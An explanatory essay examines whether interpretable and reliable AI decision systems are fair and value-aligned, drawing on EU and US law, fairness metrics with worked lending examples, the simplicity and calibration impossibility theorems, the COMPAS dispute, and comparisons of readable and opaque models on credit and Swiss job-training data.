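# Whether interpretable and reliable AI systems make fair and value-aligned decisions

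## The assumption and the terms needed to test it

Engineers, companies and regulators want artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make decisions about people, or help officials to make them, to be interpretable and reliable. Banks use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, courts to estimate who will offend again, and employers to sort job applications. A system is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand how it arrives at its outputs, and reliable to the extent that it dependably does what its makers built it to do. Neither definition includes fairness, but laws, guidelines and research papers often assume that such a system will also decide fairly and in line with human values.

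The assumption that interpretable and reliable AI systems make fair and value-aligned decisions has some merit. If a bank's staff can see why their system refused a loan, they may notice that the reason was bad, and a system that gives different answers to the same application on different days does not treat applicants alike. How well this reasoning holds depends a good deal on what people mean by these terms, and the literature uses them loosely.

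### Who makes the assumption

The fullest record comes from Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. They looked for papers from 2016 onwards that connect fairness with explainable AI, meaning methods that make a system's workings clear to people. They cut 1,003 records down to 122, followed the citations outwards, and ended with 175 articles. From these they distilled seven typical claims about what explanations do:

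1. Explanations bring about fairness, in some sense that the author leaves open.
2. They let people check and report whether a system meets a formal definition of fairness.
3. They let people trace where unfairness comes from.
4. They let people reduce it.
5. They give people what they need to judge for themselves whether a system is fair.
6. They make people feel that a system is fairer.
7. They let people build their own ideas of fairness into a system or into the way they use it.

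The wording varies a lot in strength. Among the passages that Deck and colleagues quote, Leslie (2019) called understanding a system's logic a "precondition" for its safety and fairness, and Arrieta and colleagues (2020) described explainability as a capacity to "guarantee" fairness. Others wrote only of a possible mechanism. Deck and colleagues judged many of the claims vague and found that many lacked normative grounding. For example, papers treated any use of race or gender as unfair without arguing why. Some also credited explanation methods with abilities they lack. The survey shows that the strong version of the assumption has defenders, but not how common the assumption is among AI researchers at large, because it covered only papers that already draw the connection.

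European law also links explanation to fairness. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a company that takes fully automated decisions about people must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the stated purpose of this duty is fair and transparent processing. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The scoring company had told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The court ruled that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, according to the court's press office in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The case was about what the woman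 was entitled to know, and nobody had asked the court whether the score discriminated.

Oxford Law Blogs (2018) gives an example of how explanation is supposed to lead to fairness. An explanation shows that a person's ethnicity influenced a decision, the person contests it as discriminatory, and the company must then justify the rule or stop using it. PANELFIT's *GDPR provisions*, a guide from an EU project, notes that the GDPR recital that mentions explanations also says companies should prevent discriminatory effects, so the drafters evidently had something similar in mind. But the example is convenient because the explanation names the ethnic group. If it named a postcode instead, the person would have much less to contest.

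Under *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, a person seriously affected by a decision can also demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in it. The right covers most systems on the Act's high-risk list. In July 2026, however, legislators postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The same dates apply to the duty in *Article 13* to design high-risk systems so that their users can interpret the output. It is unclear how a court would apply the right to explanation in the meantime.

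The same legislators did not treat explanation as proof of fairness. Recital 27 of the AI Act lists transparency, technical robustness and fairness as separate principles among seven. Another recital states that compliance with the transparency duties should not be taken as a sign that a system or its output is lawful. The 2026 regulation also allowed more companies and authorities to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. There would be little need for this change if explanations alone were enough for that purpose.

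American practice is similarly mixed. When a lender refuses people credit, they get a notice telling them why, and *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) reports that regulators justify these notices as a way to prevent discrimination. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was more careful in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. It wrote that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has these qualities.

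### Four things called interpretability

Suppose a lender's staff score each applicant by hand, giving three points for a missed payment in the past year, two for less than a year at the current address, and one for a postcode where many earlier borrowers defaulted. They refuse anyone with four points or more. This scoring system and a short decision tree are both interpretable models, which means they are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output.

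Most modern systems are far too complex for that, so their makers rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in one decision. Two popular methods are LIME, which varies the inputs around a single case and fits a simple model to the results, and SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs using a rule from game theory. A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the result, such as one fewer missed payment. Datta and colleagues stress that LIME and similar methods only approximate the model near the case being explained. Some critics argue that an explanation could be completely faithful only if it were identical to the model.

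Language models can also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. Anyone can read it, but the model generates it the same way as the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the outcome. Researchers can inspect the model's activations, the numbers inside a neural network while it processes an input. They search these for patterns that track a concept, such as an applicant's gender, and sometimes change a pattern to see whether the decision changes.

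These are very different kinds of evidence, so a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the others. The lender's points sheet is the decision rule, while a feature attribution estimates how a rule behaved in one case. A chain of thought may not match what happened inside the model. Activations are part of the model's actual computation, but researchers have to interpret them.

### Four parts of reliability

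Reliability also has several parts. Accuracy is how often the outputs are right. Calibration means that risk scores match actual rates, so about 30% of people with a score of 30% have the predicted outcome. Consistency means that the same case gets the same answer, even if a clerk submits it twice or rewords it without changing its meaning. Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change or someone tries to trick the system.

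A system can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) describes an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies in test photographs. An explanation method revealed that it might be relying on snow in the background. The classifier was accurate but not robust, since it could misclassify a wolf on grass. The explanation exposed a weakness that the accuracy figure did not show, and people hope explanations will expose unfairness in the same way.

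Some accounts of fairness include parts of reliability. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal, whom Deck and colleagues cite, named six components of a fair procedure: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and the possibility of correcting mistakes. The first two are also parts of reliability, so on this view a more reliable system is somewhat fairer, though the other four components still need to be assessed.

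### Measuring fairness

Bias here means a systematic shift in decisions or errors that is associated with membership of a group or with some attribute. Whether that shift is unfair is a separate judgement. Group fairness means equality between groups on a chosen measure, and the usual measures are all calculated from simple counts. Suppose the lender replaces the points sheet with a computer model that flags applicants as likely to default, and refuses everyone the model flags.

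| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would have defaulted | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, would have repaid | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, defaulted | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, repaid | 40 | 76 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

(A real lender never learns what the people it refused would have done. The table pretends that it does.)

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants default or would have defaulted, and in group B, 20 of 100. The model flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails demographic parity, which requires it to flag equal shares of both groups.

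The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flags. It is 20% in group A (10 of the 50 people who would repay) and 5% in group B (4 of 80). The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom the model misses. It is 20% in both groups (10 of 50 and 4 of 20). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome. It is 80% in both groups (40 of 50 and 16 of 20).

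The same counts are enough to check calibration. Suppose the lender assigns a default risk of 80% to each flagged applicant and 20% to everyone else. The 80% figure matches the default rate among flagged applicants in both groups. The 20% figure matches the rate among unflagged applicants in group A, where 10 of 50 default, but is four times the actual rate in group B, where 4 of 80 do.

The same table supports two conflicting answers to whether the model is fair. The lender can call it fair because a flag indicates the same risk of default in both groups. An applicant in group A who would have repaid can call it unfair because she was four times as likely to be refused as a similar applicant in group B. Building the model more carefully would not satisfy everyone, since mathematicians have proved that several measures of fairness conflict whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.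 Datta and colleagues count more than 21 technical definitions of fairness. Some of them concern individuals rather than groups and typically require that similar people receive similar treatment, which leaves open what makes two people similar.

Filling in such a table does not require looking inside the model. Deck and colleagues use this point against the claim that fairness requires explanation. They argue that where the concern is fair outcomes, counts by group can show whether a system meets a chosen standard. The counts do not show why the rates differ between groups.

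Withholding a protected attribute, such as race, often fails to stop a model from using that information, because some permitted inputs are proxies, which carry information about the attribute. If most of group A lives in a few districts, the postcode line on the lender's old points sheet has much of the effect that a line for group membership would have. Weller notes that it may be possible to reconstruct the missing attribute from other inputs with high confidence, yet simply removing the attribute is still a widespread practice. An explanation in which race has little or no weight therefore does not establish that the model treats the groups equally.

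"Fair" has other senses that make the assumption look stronger than it is. Psychologists distinguish the fairness of outcomes from the fairness of the procedure and from informational fairness, which means giving people an adequate account of a decision. Explaining a decision makes it fairer in the informational sense almost by definition, but doesn't show that the outcome was fair. Whether people feel that a system is fair is also a separate matter. A good explanation might raise trust in a discriminatory system, and Deck and colleagues argue that the aim should be for people to regard a system as fair only when it is.

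### Fairness as one value among several

Value alignment is agreement between what a system pursues or prefers and the values it is meant to serve. Fairness is one of those values. The seven principles in the AI Act's recital also include human oversight, privacy, and social and environmental well-being. A lending system could treat groups A and B identically on every measure and still steer all its customers into loans they cannot afford. It would be fair between the groups but badly aligned with borrowers' interests, and perhaps well aligned with the lender's. Anyone who claims that a system is aligned therefore has to say whose values they mean.

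The values also conflict with each other. Datta and colleagues describe how American credit law restricts lenders' collection of demographic data, which protects a sensitive attribute but also helps discrimination in mortgage lending persist. They argue more broadly that technical definitions of fairness, privacy and transparency imperfectly represent the values behind them. They cite a study in which people who understood demographic parity better tended to like it less. A system that meets a formal definition may therefore miss what the people it affects care about.

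### How seeing a fault could lead to a fair decision

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing "ensures" with "helps". The claim that interpretability ensures fairness covers every case, so one interpretable but unfair system refutes it. The claim that it helps is weaker but harder to test, because it requires comparing how much bias people find or remove when they have the explanation with how much they find or remove without it, or by simply counting outcomes by group. PANELFIT makes this weaker claim when it suggests that tracing the reasons for a wrong decision "could help prevent future mistakes". Interpretability could also make no difference to fairness, or could harm it, as when a company shows the public an innocent-looking explanation of a discriminatory model, which researchers call fairwashing.

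If interpretability does lead to fairer decisions, it has to do so through people. Deck and colleagues describe a sequence of detecting unfairness, analysing its sources and mitigating it. Spelled out a little further, the route has four steps:

1. The fault shows in what the system or the explanation displays.
2. Someone recognises it as a fault.
3. That person can and will correct it.
4. The correction holds in use.

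The route works only if all four steps succeed. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole route would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates how quite good explanations could still yield disappointing results.

The lender's points sheet shows the postcode line in full but not who lives in those postcodes, so only part of the fault is visible. Post-hoc methods can hide more. Deck and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP do not account for correlations between inputs, which proxies depend on.

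A reviewer needs a standard of what is wrong to recognise a fault, and the obvious standard can mislead. Deck and colleagues give the example of using test scores to predict success at college. Wealthier students can pay for training and retake the exam, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account may be fairer. A reviewer who regards every use of race as a fault would remove it from the model, which could leave the disadvantaged group worse off.

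It also matters who sees an explanation and what they can do about it. A rejected applicant can contest her own refusal, but only the company can change the model, and it may not want to. Weller distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary, and worries that companies will offer empty explanations to soothe their customers. He cites a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason and 93% of the time when they gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", almost as often as with a real one. Queuing for a photocopier is very different from being refused credit, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people scrutinise explanations merely because they receive them.

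Corrections can also stop working. If the lender removes the postcode line, a newer model may infer much the same information from the applicant's employer or shopping habits. Applicants change over time, so a correction that worked on old records may not work on next year's. Amsterdam corrected bias in an interpretable welfare-fraud model before piloting it, then found a different bias once the pilot was live.

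A model's target is the quantity that developers train it to predict. A reliable model can have the wrong target, because that quantity may differ from what its users care about. Suppose the lender wants to know who will fail to repay, but its records show only whose debts its staff passed to collectors. Suppose too that the staff did this after one missed payment for group A and after three for group B. A model trained on those records could be accurate, well calibrated, consistent and robust, and these qualities would make it reproduce the staff's double standard more faithfully. The table of counts would not reveal the double standard, because "defaulted" in the table would itself mean "went to collectors". A points sheet fitted to the same records would not reveal it either, because it lists the inputs and their weights but not how the staff decided whom to count as a defaulter.

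## What proofs show about simple models and calibrated scores

A mathematical proof applies only to systems that meets its assumptions, but it applies to all of them, however carefully people built them. Two sets of proofs are relevant to the idea that interpretable and reliable systems are fair. The first is about rules simplified so that people can follow them. The second is about calibrated risk scores, and it explains why the lender and the applicant from group A could interpret the same table so differently.

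### Two theorems about simple rules

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, studied how simplifying a rule for ranking applicants affects a disadvantaged group. In their model, a function f maps each applicant's features to their true qualification, such as the chance of finishing a degree. Two applicants with the same features are equally qualified, whatever their group. One group is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have the features that lead to a high f. More exactly, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises with f.

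A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes some features and ignores the rest, as in "good grades, any essay", and every applicant in the cell gets the cell's average f as a score. Each end point of a short decision tree is one such cell. The college admits applicants in descending order of score until it runs out of places. Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure efficiency as the average f of the admitted applicants, and equity as the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

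They illustrate the problem with a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 120 applicants have good grades. Those with strong essays would finish their degrees (f = 1), and those with weak essays would not (f = 0). The advantaged group has 80 applicants with strong essays and 20 with weak ones. The disadvantaged group has 10 of each. A college that looks only at grades gives everyone a score of 0.75, because 90 of the 120 would finish. If it has 90 places, it must draw lots, and the ten disadvantaged applicants with strong essays cannot stand out. The table compares this rule with three others, using averages wherever the college draws lots.

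| How the college ranks the 120 applicants | Admitted with strong essays | Admitted from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| By grades only | 67.5 | 15 |
| Strong writers from the disadvantaged group first, then everyone else | 68.2 | 17.3 |
| By grades and group | 72 | 0 |
| By grades and essays | 90 | 10 |

The first theorem is that every simple rule that lumps together applicants with different qualifications has an alternative that is at least as efficient and equitable for any number of places, and both more efficient and more equitable for some number. In the example, the college can take the ten strong writers from the disadvantaged group out of the cell and rank them first, with a score of 1. The other 110 applicants then score 0.73. The college admits slightly more people who will finish and more people from the disadvantaged group.

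The proof generalises this move. If a cell ignores group membership, it contains the same kinds of applicant from both groups, so its best-qualified kind includes some disadvantaged applicants. Ranking some of these disadvantaged applicants separately, at their true value, moves them up because they are better than the cell's average. In the remaining rules, every cell that combines different kinds of applicant contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that under these rules some advantaged applicants must outrank disadvantaged applicants with identical features. Moving one or both sets of applicants towards their true value then raises both efficiency and equity.

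The second theorem shows that adding group membership to a simplified rule that ignored it favors the advantaged group. Among applicants with good grades, the advantaged group averages 0.8 (80 of 100) and the disadvantaged group 0.5 (10 of 20). A college that knows this and cares only about efficiency will give all 90 places to the advantaged group. The proof shows that, in every cell that mixes applicants with different qualifications, splitting the cell by group moves the advantaged members up and the disadvantaged members down. This happens because the advantaged members are more concentrated at the cell's upper levels, so their average is higher.

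A college that read the essays would gain nothing from knowing an applicant's group, because f does not depend on it. Simplifying the rule therefore creates a reason to discriminate. A college can still refuse to use group membership, which avoids this particular harm.

Another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's constructions shows that group membership can even be more useful than a real qualification. Suppose applicants need at least two of three skills to be qualified, and each skill is present, independently, in 90% of the advantaged group and 10% of the disadvantaged group. The groups are the same size, and the college admits half of all applicants but can check only one fact about each. If it admits everyone with the first skill, 91% of its students are qualified. If it admits the whole advantaged group instead, 97% are. These groups differ much more than most real groups do.

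Something similar may happen in hiring. Some localities barred employers from asking about criminal records, to help applicants who had them. Agan and Starr found in a large field experiment, cited by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, that racial disparities in callbacks then increased significantly. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see applicants' records used race to guess who had one.

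### How far the simplicity theorems reach

The theorem guarantees only that some better rule exists, so a complex model can still be less fair than a simple one. In the last row of the table, the college reads every essay and admits only strong writers, but it takes 10 people from the disadvantaged group, compared with 15 under the grades-only lottery. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own example, ranking applicants by their true f is also less equitable than the simple rule at some admission rates.

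The better rule in the table works by treating the two groups differently, so an institution barred from using group membership could not adopt it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan respond that many such distinctions, like whether an applicant comes from a disadvantaged area, are a normal part of admissions, and that lawmakers should know the drawbacks of prohibiting them. The rule constructed in their proof may also choose at random between applicants with identical features, which would be hard to justify to those rejected.

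The model also leaves out several sources of unfairness in real decisions, because it assumes that f is known and means the same for both groups. The double standard in the lender's records breaks this assumption, and so do college test scores that wealthier students can pay to raise.

The disadvantage must also hold at every level of qualification. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a counterexample in which the advantaged group has the higher average f overall (0.182 against 0.174), but the disadvantaged group has the higher average both among applicants with the more important feature and among those without it. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. In this case, adding group membership to the simple rule raises both efficiency and equity, and no alternative beats the resulting rule on both.

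Simplification is also only one way to make a system interpretable. The theorems cover a short decision tree, which averages people within cells, but not the lender's points sheet, which adds up weights. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to scores of that kind. The theorems do not cover post-hoc explanations either, because explaining a complex model does not simplify it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that people may find interpretable models easier to audit, a benefit the theorems do not include.

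A simple rule may lose very little. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when the data have meaningful features, the need to trade accuracy for interpretability is a "myth". She and her colleagues wrote in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. Her explanation in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) is that when outcomes are noisy, many models are about equally good, and some of them tend to be simple. The college, for example, could ignore essays with almost no loss if they added very little to the information in grades.

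In some cases, the readable model performs worse. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared an opaque model with a readable one that adds up a separate curve for each input. Given one random person with the outcome being predicted and one without, the opaque model ranked the pair correctly 91.7% of the time and the readable model 90.0%.

Rudin's argument weakens the practical case against simple models, but it is about accuracy, and a small loss of accuracy can accompany a larger loss of equity. Moving from the first row of the college table to the second increases the number of strong writers by 1% and the number of students from the disadvantaged group by 15%. However, developers don't know f in practice, and a complex model fit to limited data may pick up noise and end up further from f than a simple model would.

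### The dispute over COMPAS

The proofs about calibration grew out of an argument over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* accused the score of bias against Black defendants. Its companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the figures for Broward County, Florida. It treats medium and high scores as "higher risk" and counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

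| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised error rates, reporting that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, objected that ProPublica had neglected base rates, and pointed out that a higher-risk score indicated roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica answered that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after it adjusted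 for reoffending, criminal history, age and gender.

### Why the error rates had to differ

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that the two sides were describing consequences of the same arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate, and TPR the true positive rate, the share of people with the outcome being predicted whom the model flags (one minus the false negative rate).

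In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. With a PPV of 75%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every three correct ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

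FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose a lender's model has a PPV of 0.75 and a TPR of 0.6 in both groups, and that the default rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Of 100 applicants in group A, 50 would default. The model correctly flags 30 of them and wrongly flags 10 of the 50 who would repay, so the false positive rate is 20%. Of 100 applicants in group B, 20 would default. The model correctly flags 12 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 who would repay, so the false positive rate is 5%. The rates differ because p/(1 − p), the only term on the right of the formula that differs between the groups, is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B.

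The COMPAS figures fit the formula. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate for Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher PPV, which lowers the ratio.

Differences in criminal history do not account for the whole gap. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The remaining gap doesn't prove that the score treats race unfairly, since base rates can also differ between Black and white defendants with similar records.

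A developer can choose which measure to give up. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5% without changing its PPV, the lender's model would have to catch only 15% of group A's defaulters instead of 60%. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the COMPAS false positive rates while keeping the PPVs unchanged would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. The developer could instead let the PPVs differ, for example by using a separate cutoff for each group. If the lender's model had a TPR of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, its PPV would be 75% in group A but 43% in group B, where most flags would be wrong. Chouldechova thought that unequal PPVs might be the best choice in some cases, and noted that even small differences in PPV allow large changes in the error rates.

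### The same conflict without a cutoff

A score can be calibrated in two groups without giving them equal positive predictive values (PPVs). Suppose 60% and 90% are the only scores above a cutoff, and both are perfectly calibrated in both groups. If half the flagged people in group A have each score, group A's PPV is 75%. If everyone flagged in group B has the lower score, group B's PPV is 60%. A flagged person in group A is then more likely to have the predicted outcome than a flagged person in group B.

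Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, therefore worked with the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Their proof uses the fact that the scores in a calibrated group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Let p be the group's base rate, y the average score of people who have the outcome, and x the average score of everyone else. Then (1 − p)x + py = p. If the last two conditions hold, x and y are the same for both groups and must satisfy this equation for both base rates. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the equations are x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, and the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so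 everyone who will default must have a score of 100% and everyone who will repay must have a score of zero.

Perfect prediction is therefore one exception to the conflict. The other is equal base rates, which make the two equations identical. A lender could then satisfy all three conditions by giving every applicant a score equal to the shared base rate, though that score would be useless for choosing between them. Even with equal base rates, a given model may not meet all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

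The result holds for scores from any source, including a points sheet, a neural network and a judge's private estimates, so making a model interpretable does not remove the conflict. Better modelling helps only as far as it brings prediction close to perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) adds further conflicts, extending the analysis from particular combinations of fairness criteria to every finite checklist of them. It also proves that, when base rates differ, removing all group information from the inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves nothing that helps predict the outcome.

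### Which measure should give way

People can accept these proofs and still disagree about COMPAS. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, argued that the dispute came down to an ethical question about what fairness means. The case for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that otherwise a judge has an incentive to treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their race. The case for equal error rates is that people who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher score than similar people in another group.

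The harm an error causes also depends on how the score is used. If judges added 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a higher-risk score, then at the COMPAS error rates, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. If the score were used to offer support instead, a false positive might benefit the defendant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive imprisons someone who would not have offended. It suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold.

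These recommendations are reasonable, but they are value judgements, and a victim of crime might weigh errors in detention differently. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) also distinguishes the fairness of a model from the justice of the decisions people make with it. Calibration is a property of the score alone, so a court cannot defend its detention policy merely by showing that its scores are calibrated.

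### What the proofs leave open

The impossibility results show that reliability does not guarantee fairness if fairness includes equal error rates. A perfectly calibrated score can still produce more false positives in one group. However, the size of the conflict depends on the case. If the base rates in the lending example were 50% and 45% instead of 50% and 20%, the false positive rates would be 20% and about 16%, a gap many people might tolerate. The problem does arise in practice, as it did when Amsterdam had to deal with conflicting fairness measures in its welfare-fraud model.

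The proofs also use outcomes as recorded, whether or not the records are accurate. Chouldechova warned that her data recorded arrests, although the real concern is crime. According to the FBI figures she cites, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police caught offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates could differ between groups even if the true ones did not. The formula would still hold for the records, but part of the apparent conflict would come from policing.

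Changing the records does not necessarily solve this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study. Decisions can also change base rates, for instance if people behave differently once they know how a lender or a court will judge them. The classic proofs assume that behaviour is fixed, but *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) relaxes that assumption.

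The simplicity theorems compare a simple rule with an ideal alternative that a real institution may be unable to find or forbidden to use, so even more has to be measured. To learn whether a bank's decision tree treats group A worse than a neural network would, someone has to run both on the same applicants.

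## Comparisons of readable and opaque models on the same data

Two recent studies each compared readable and opaque models on the same people, and they got opposite results. In a study of loan applications, the readable model treated a marginalised group less unequally than the opaque one did. In a study that assigned Swiss job-seekers to training courses, the readable model's decisions depended much more on gender and nationality than the opaque model's did. Part of the reason is that models of the same type and accuracy can differ widely in fairness, so the result depends on which models the researchers happen to compare.

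### Loan applications

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared readable and opaque models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. The readable model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The opaque models were a neural network and a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees.

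AUC (area under the curve) is how often a model ranks a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The disparate-impact ratio is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. A lender that approves 60% of the first group and 80% of the second has a ratio of 0.75. Under US hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

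The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and, although it used no sensitive attributes, a ratio of 0.67. The neural network ranked applicants better, with an AUC of 0.792, but its ratio was only 0.58. The readable model was fairer on this measure but still well short of 0.80. Even among applicants who would repay, its approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the marginalised group.

Alcarva then tried to correct the bias. One method, reweighting, makes some records count for more during training, such as those of people from the disadvantaged group who repaid, until group and outcome are no longer associated in the data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Alcarva does not specify in the abstract which model was reweighted, so the result cannot be attributed to either the readable or the opaque type. For any of the models, the ratio would have risen by at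 least 0.18, twice the difference between the logistic regression and the neural network. Another method, adversarial debiasing, penalises a model whenever a second model can guess people's group from its output. It reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. This AUC is higher than that of the original logistic regression, so the corrected model was probably one of the complex ones.

For this lender, correcting for bias mattered more than choosing a readable model. Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study on fairness-aware machine learning for credit scoring problems*, also found that fairness-aware models balanced fairness and accuracy better than conventional ones.

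The low ratios do not prove discrimination. The French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) regards that conclusion as a further judgement about norms and context. Different default rates may also explain part of the gap.

### Courses for Swiss job-seekers

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, studied people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They estimated how many of the next 31 months each person would be employed after a computer course, a vocational course, one of three other programmes, or no programme. They then compared several rules for assigning people to programmes. The opaque rule gave each person the programme with the highest estimate. The readable rule was a decision tree that asked at most three questions about age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. One version could also ask about gender and nationality.

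Bearth and colleagues measured how strongly the assignments were associated with gender and nationality using Cramér's V:

V = √[χ² / (N(C − 1))]

Here N is the number of people, and χ² measures how far the number of people from each group on each course differs from what it would be if every group had the same mix of courses. C is the smaller of the number of groups and the number of courses. V is 0 if there is no association and 1 if it is perfect. With two groups of equal size and two equally common courses, V is the difference between the shares of the two groups on a given course, so a V of 0.46 would mean that 73% of one group and 27% of the other went on the computer course.

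| How people were assigned | Average months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Black box | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Tree that could use gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that could not | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree adjusted for fairness | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Everyone on the computer course | 17.87 | 0 |

(Caseworkers put only about a quarter of people on any programme, whereas the computed rules put everyone on one, so the first row is not a fair test of the caseworkers.)

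The ordinary trees were much more strongly associated with gender and nationality than the black box was. Readability may not be the only cause, because the black box also had far more information about each person. But as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems would suggest, a tree limited to three questions may predict better by using one on gender or nationality if the answer stands in for details the tree leaves out.

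The association also gained very little from the tree with the highest V, which kept people in work only about one day longer, on average, than sending everyone on the computer course.

Removing gender and nationality from the tree reduced V from 0.459 to 0.266. However, removing them raised V from 0.263 to 0.379 when Bearth and colleagues counted only work in months 13 to 24, and from 0.252 to 0.354 when they counted only work in months 20 to 31. They suggest that other inputs acted as proxies for the two attributes and made the assignments less equal than using the attributes directly did.

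The adjusted tree avoids this by comparing people with others of the same gender and nationality. It splits them by their rank within that group, such as whether their earnings were in the bottom third, rather than by a fixed amount. The researchers then convert each rank back into francs or years to make the tree readable, which produces different thresholds for Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men and foreign women. A reviewer who objected to any use of gender or nationality would reject this tree, even though its assignments were the least associated with those attributes of any tree in the table.

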